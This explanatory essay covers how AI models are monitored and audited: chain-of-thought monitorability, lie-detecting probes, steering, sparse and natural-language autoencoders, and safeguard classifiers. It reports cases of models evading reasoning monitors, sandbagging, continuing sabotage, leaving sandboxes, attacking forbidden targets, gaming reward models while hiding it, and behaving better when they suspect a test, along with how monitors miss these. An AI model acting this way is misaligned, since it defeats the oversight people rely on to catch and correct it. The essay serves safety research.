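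The argument doesn't cover plans simple enough for a model to make without writing out its reasoning. It also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning a model writes is the real reason for what it does. When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to some health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning appeared to justify those answers independently. A monitor reading that reasoning would have trouble detecting the opinion's influence.

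Other models have the same weakness. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview take over partway through an attempt to sabotage research. The later of two Mythos Preview versions continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its outputs were much more likely to conflict with its written reasoning.

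Models may also learn about monitors from their training data. Researchers at the University of Canterbury and Google DeepMind trained open models on documents describing a monitor, but gave them no examples of disguised reasoning. On a task that involved concealing a defect, one model's rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7 to 25.7 per cent. This result overstates the danger for ordinary training, because the documents explained how to avoid the monitor and the researchers selected the versions that did so best. Still, publishing how a monitor works could make it less effective.

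### How GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. OpenAI scores it by multiplying the share of bad runs that the monitor catches by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad runs and clears 80 per cent of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, because it clears no good runs.

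By this measure, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor sees only the reasoning, and generally harder when the monitor sees both reasoning and actions. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the difference disappears when it writes at length.

Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions, but part of that improvement is not reassuring. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully.

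Other tests measured whether Astra could evade a monitor if it tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, ran some of them.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about its own style or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed such an instruction (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
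| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, when the model had instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

OpenAI asked Astra which official was known by a certain nickname and told it to think about anything except the question. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This shows that reasoning written in clear English can be useless to a monitor. It doesn't show that Astra can disguise a long calculation, because the question only required recall.

 

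The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is the most worrying result for monitoring, because it means a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The Institute cautions that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Nobody has fully explained the change. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises the possibility that the cause is recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This would allow the model to do more reasoning steps without writing them down. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the model's design do not account for its greater control over its reasoning, but the essay expresses doubt about this.

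In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI lists the loss of monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. It adds that the finding rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both points are fair, but a monitor is most valuable when a model's good behaviour is less reliable than its developers thought.

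For openly destructive acts, watching what the model does may be enough. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. OpenAI did not ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. The reasoning-only monitor caught far fewer attacks than before, while a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

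Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to catch this way. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model doesn't know the right one or is pretending not to. When OpenAI told two of its models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its working monitoring system caught almost none of it from either model. OpenAI concedes it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

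This is the most plausible gap that white-box methods could fill, and OpenAI is looking into monitors that read activations. But further training may also fill it. Researchers from the MATS programme, Redwood Research and Anthropic further trained models that deliberately underperformed, first on examples from a weaker model and then with rewards from it. This recovered 86 to 99 per cent of the models' ability without anyone interpreting their activations. It worked much less well on a model that could tell when it was in training, so evaluation awareness is a problem here too.

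### What the 2026 attacks show

Poor containment explains the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face more simply than a lack of interpretability does, since agents that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a company on it. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring of every run in which Astra uses tools, staff who can stop a run, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees use it. None of these measures requires understanding a model's activations, though they may just have been the quickest to introduce. Amodei attributes Anthropic's less severe incidents partly to broken training environments, which would also be a fault in the setup.

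Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but many programs run on badly secured computers without attacking anyone, so the agents must also have had some inclination to attack. After the attack, OpenAI designed a test for that inclination. It gave models the hardest problems from the cybersecurity benchmark involved in the incident and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs with its usual safeguards off and its reasoning effort at the maximum.

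A behavioural test therefore revealed the inclination in more than half of attempts. OpenAI could have found it before July without interpretability, if somebody had thought of the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also found earlier hints when it examined internal models from four companies in February and March 2026, with access to the models' raw reasoning. It found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, but no clear sign of long-term power-seeking outside artificial scenarios.

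The right test is easy to design after an attack. Searching the agents' internals might have revealed the inclination before anyone knew to test for it, but nobody has shown that it would have. The attack is therefore weak evidence that neglecting interpretability made things worse.

Transcripts are less helpful in explaining why a model oversteps. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clearer instructions evidently make such attacks much rarer, and the tests showed this without anyone examining the model's internals.

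However, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the first result exaggerates the danger. But the Institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted scope. Such a remark in a transcript therefore does not show that the model would leave real systems alone. Researchers have to change the belief to see whether it affects the behaviour.

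### What Anthropic learned from internals

Anthropic's newest model appears much better behaved than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

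Anthropic had already found unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and it looked for the same thing inside Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

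This figure includes awareness that the model never wrote down, so it could not have come from reading the transcripts alone. It is also less informative than it looks, because it would be the same whether noticing a test made the model more careful or more reckless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

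Anthropic's wider safety case, set out in its August *Risk Report* (2026), relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to undermine its argument. Anthropic has therefore released a model that behaves better in tests but is also better at concealment, which makes the test results harder to trust.

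Anthropic could learn more by suppressing Mythos 5.2's internal representation of being tested and rerunning the sandbox scenarios, much as it did in a steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model still broke the rules in only about 3 per cent of scenarios, the improvement would be much easier to believe. If the rate rose towards 39 per cent, and the intervention had not disrupted something else, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that the model had mainly become better at recognising tests.

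## Checking a model for a known property

To suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, researchers first have to find that recognition in the model's activations. They know what they are looking for and can make as many examples of it as they like, which makes the search easier. Looking for a property chosen in advance is the most practical use of interpretability so far, and both Google and Anthropic have used it in their products.

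### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know when a model is lying. They collect answers they know to be lies and answers they know to be honest, run each through the model, and record the activation at one layer. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Say the lies give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the honest answers give (1, 2) and (2, 3).

A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and an offset b. Its score for an activation h is

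score = w·h + b

where w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. A training program adjusts w and b to reduce the errors on the labelled examples, while the weights of the model itself stay fixed. If the program settles on w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the first lie scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 3 = 2 and the second scores 3. The honest answers score −3 and −2.

To classify a new answer, the researchers compare its score with a threshold. An answer with the activation (3, 2) scores 1, so they would flag it as a lie with a threshold of 0 but not with a threshold of 1.5. A higher threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed lies.

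The training program will use any difference between the two groups, including one the researchers didn't intend. If most of the lies came from prompts that asked the model to play a character, the probe might learn to detect role-play. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a common type of deception probe does often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

### How steering works

A probe reads an activation, while steering changes it. To find a steering vector, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose prompts describing a test give (4, 3) and (2, 3), which average (3, 3), and prompts describing ordinary work give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is then v = (3, 3) − (1, 2) = (2, 1). Averaging tends to cancel out whatever varies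 within each set, such as the topic.

To make the model treat its situation less like a test, the researchers subtract the vector while the model is running:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, an activation of (4, 3) becomes (2, 2). Multiplying by v shows how test-like an activation is. The average test prompt scores 9 and the average ordinary prompt 4, and the subtraction has taken this activation from 11 to 6. Adding v would make it more test-like. With α = 3 the activation would become (−2, 0), which resembles neither set of prompts, and a real model pushed that far may write nonsense.

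Unlike probing, steering can provide evidence about causes. If subtracting a vector changes what the model does, something along that direction affects its behaviour, though the researchers may still be wrong about what it is.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a large-scale use of steering in a safety audit. In 2025 Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempted it to misbehave for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80 per cent of cases, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

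Anthropic compared the final model with a version from earlier in training, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Several features related to fake or fictional content were more active in the final model when it read the honeypot prompts, before it wrote any response. Anthropic chose ten features that might contribute to evaluation awareness, along with four vectors made from contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI simply having a conversation. Each vector came from a single pair of prompts, so it may have included incidental differences in wording.

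The researchers then subtracted the 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Each subtraction made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was zero or 1 to 5 per cent. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files showing that it had shared company secrets. With a testing vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

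Anthropic concludes only that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the tests had been hiding a true misalignment rate of 8 per cent. Even the weaker claim needs support, because steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it behave badly. To check, Anthropic also subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features, and none caused misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered, although the control did not match the strength of the four vectors made from prompts, which varied.

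There are several reasons not to take the 8 per cent literally. It is the highest result from 14 attempts, and Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the model's output. Even for a single vector, 8 cases out of 100 would be compatible with a rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. Steering may also have had side effects. When the steered model deleted the files, it did not discuss the decision, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action without thinking much about the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning somewhat.

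The figure could also be too low, since subtracting a vector may remove only part of the model's awareness. Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would do these things if it believed the scenarios were real, so neither 0 nor 8 per cent can be checked against a true rate. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so it may have behaved well partly because it had practised.

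Other tests gave weaker results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always wrote that it was being tested and never misbehaved. Steering produced misbehaviour in one or a few cases, whereas Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40 per cent. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic also steered the model during longer conversations led by an automated auditor. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules. But the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own.

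Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* is right that the results do not suggest the model was secretly misaligned, because even in the most effective experiments it behaved about as well as its predecessors or better. Anthropic also found that an earlier version of the model from training was more sensitive to steering than the final one, which suggests some of the improvement was genuine.

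Anthropic could tell without interpretability that the model recognised the tests, because the model usually wrote that it was being tested. Steering gave a rough idea of how much this affected its behaviour. Steering also changed the model's behaviour in the file-deletion scenario, where the unsteered model had not mentioned a test. Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions suspecting a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, would not have caught that case.

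### Probes for lies

Evaluating a lie detector is harder than building one, because researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. If they train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, and then it isn't lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) dealt with this by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated a sentence into French for her, but when she asked, it said it had no information about her gender.

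Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured lie detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5. Two types of probe scored 0.85 and 0.81 when the researchers told models to lie, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

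Part of the problem was the threshold. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie. The better-known probe still scored lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary harmless answers, made it almost useless. An auditor examining a new model would face the same difficulty, because they would have no known lies to help set the threshold.

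The best results since then come from FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 types of situation. The more complex probes took input from many tokens and six layers at once. Almost all the lies in the training data contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so labelling them didn't require knowing what a particular model believed.

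The researchers tested the probes on agents with an ordinary task and a secret second task that the user had not asked for. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent on one set of scenarios, while the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7 per cent.

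The difference was larger at the low false-alarm rates that a working monitor needs. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen3.5 model's harmful steps than a text monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out monitors that read the chain of thought, because they expect future models to become harder to monitor that way. Their result therefore shows what a probe could add if written reasoning stopped being useful, but it doesn't show that a probe is better than reading the reasoning now.

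A second test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. One of these models can lie by giving the same denial that another gives truthfully, so a monitor that reads only the visible answers cannot tell which is lying. The probes had an AUROC between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five of the eight models, 81 and 83 per cent on the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 63 per cent on the one that deliberately did badly at maths.

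A much simpler method did equally well, which weakens this argument for reading activations. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 91.3 per cent for this method and 90.8 per cent for the most complex probe. The simpler method requires access to the model's output probabilities, but no interpretation of its internals. Similarly, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the winner of one track of a lie-detection competition based its score on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, even though entrants could use the model's internals.

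How well a probe works also depends on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to business customers, and to behave normally with customers on the free plan. In conversations with business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, with 2 per cent false alarms. With free customers it caught only 2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free customer. If so, the probe may be working correctly, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would find nothing wrong.

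A single direction is also unlikely to represent lying in general. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. A probe trained on one kind of lie may rely on only a few of them. This would help explain why, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes, detectors often fail on kinds of lie unlike those in their training data.

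### A hundred lies in a million answers

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are lies, and a probe catches 95 per cent of the lies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest responses. It flags 95 lies and 9,999 honest responses, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged responses is a lie.

The developer can't punish or retrain the model on the basis of one flag, but the probe narrows the search. About 1 in 106 flagged responses is deceptive, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all responses. A check that takes more compute, such as a language model that reads the whole transcript, now has to examine only about 1 per cent of the responses.

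If the second check confirms 90 per cent of the real lies and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 86 lies and 100 honest responses remain, so nearly half are lies. A person who spends five minutes on each could review them in about 16 hours, compared with 841 hours for everything the probe flagged.

The second check can't catch the 5 lies that the probe missed. The developer could lower the probe's threshold to catch more lies, but this would also produce more false alarms. If the probe then caught 99 per cent of lies and flagged 5 per cent of honest responses, 89 lies and 500 honest responses would still be flagged after the same second check.

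All this assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag fiction as deception, the second might confirm half of the probe's false alarms, leaving about 5,000. It therefore helps to pair a probe with a method that works differently, even if that method is no more accurate.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

The companies that have put probes into products use them mainly to detect harmful requests from users. This is easier than detecting lies, because experts can usually label a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes.

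*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of data, including prompts of up to a million tokens. For comparison, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the prompts.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
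|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

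The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. For example, if 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 8 each and the other 990 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is −0.91 and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest, which here would be 8. However, a long harmless prompt contains many such runs, and one of them may score highly by chance. This probably explains why the selected probe wrongly flagged more long harmless prompts.

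Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with the language model. The system allows a request if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. The language model classifies the cases in between. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the user.

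Google DeepMind says these findings informed the probes it now uses in public versions of Gemini. It also acknowledges that its techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe missed over 40 per cent of attacks disguised in a story, which any user can write.

Anthropic built a similar system to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. When the probe's score is high enough, a second model reads the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two, with 55 per cent on the probe and 45 per cent on the second model.

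The base-rate problem affects this system too, since very few of Claude's users want to build weapons. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for the second stage. In a month of trials on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The second stage therefore removed about 99 per cent of the probe's flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because it does not refuse anyone. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required, compared with 23.7 per cent for the company's previous system, which used no probe.

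The two stages also seem to make different mistakes, as a good pair of checks should. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. But Anthropic measured this on attempted attacks, so it is evidence that the two stages miss different attacks, and little evidence about whether they raise different false alarms.

Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on many different harmful questions. Amodei hopes to block all jailbreaks. No one has shown that this is possible, but a probe has already made them harder to find, and using it doesn't require an explanation of how Claude works.

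## Searching a model for unknown problems

An auditor examining a new model before release also wants to find problems nobody has thought of, such as an aim the model accidentally picked up from a few bad documents in its training data. Probes don't help with these problems, because nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't imagined. Auditors therefore use methods that describe activations without needing labels. They look for anything odd in the descriptions, use it to form a guess about the model, and test that guess with a different method.

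### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic used to find features for fake and fictional content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset. The list f is much longer than h, but most of its entries should be zero for any one activation. A training program adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce

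loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead.

In the layer described earlier, two neurons represent French, dogs and cookery, and a French text about dogs produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). If the encoder gives French and dogs a strength of 1 each, the decoder adds their arrows and rebuilds the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the encoder gives each a strength of 0.5, the decoder rebuilds only half the activation, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. Training therefore favours strengths of 1, which are also the correct values.

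But suppose the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, "French text about dogs", with the direction (0.5, 0.87). Using this feature alone also rebuilds the activation exactly, and the loss is only 0.1. The autoencoder would therefore learn this feature, even though the model represents French and dogs separately. With a real model, researchers have no list of true concepts to compare the features with, so they can't easily tell when this has happened.

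In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but it is the only case in which anyone can check the recovered features against the true ones.

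### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use anything in the activation.

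Researchers trained detectors to spot harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, on 4,046 prompts. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. One detector, a linear probe, had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

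One reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.003 on prompts like those in training. A test on familiar data alone would hardly have shown the loss.

Google DeepMind's team deprioritized research on improving sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups were also getting poor results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about that research, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness.

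Google DeepMind's comparison tested detection of a property that researchers had already chosen and labelled, which is what probes are for, so its results are less discouraging for the search for unknown problems than they look. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reveal what researchers did not think to label, and one did so in the same project. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was one that responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected the data before they trained their final detectors, and this correction probably contributed to the linear probe's success.

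Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding faults in datasets and for exploring failures that nobody understands. Even this advantage may be small, because Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading patterns in data with simpler tools.

### A model with a planted aim

In 2025 Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a model to see whether investigators could find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

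In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting it. An investigator could notice the chocolate fairly easily. It was harder to discover that the model behaved in all these odd ways because it knew they exploited errors in reward models.

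Marks and colleagues used the model to test whether teams with black-box or white-box access could find this motive. This test is probably the exercise Amodei described, in which several teams succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

Those successes are weaker evidence for interpretability than they seem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* points out that earlier success on this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. In a real model, the text responsible for a problem might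 be extremely rare, or no particular text might be responsible.

### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If V(h) is the description, training reduces the average of

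loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over activations from a large amount of text.

The two copies learn in different ways. Training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original activation. Nobody has a correct description to train the verbaliser on, so it learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the kinds that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser begins by writing nonsense.

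The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance it explains. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries typically bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code in which, say, "cheese" meant that the user was lying. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the text would mislead anyone who read it. To test for this, Anthropic's researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well, which suggests it was relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the researchers think a code would probably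 emerge with enough training. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

False details are a more common problem. For example, the verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. Because the mistake is close to the text's subject, it may have done little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

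Anyone can catch the verbaliser's mistakes about the text by rereading it, but can't check its claims about what the model was thinking that way. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never did. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. These rules worked for claims about the text, where the researchers could test them, but may not work as well for claims about the model's thoughts.

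### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Because of these problems, Anthropic treated the descriptions as a source of guesses when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message contained any plausible clue. The message later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language.

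This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They looked for such examples and found them. The examples are strong corroboration because anyone with access to the training data can see them without relying on the verbaliser.

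In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a plan to mislead the user. The references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

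They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that it relied more on this answer than on the tool's. This supports the account of where the number came from, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model meant to conceal anything.

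The researchers also used the method to measure how often the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

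Nobody can compare these figures with what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the figures moved when they changed things that should affect the belief. Steering the model towards its representation of being tested raised the figure, and steering it away lowered it. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations look more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged every time.

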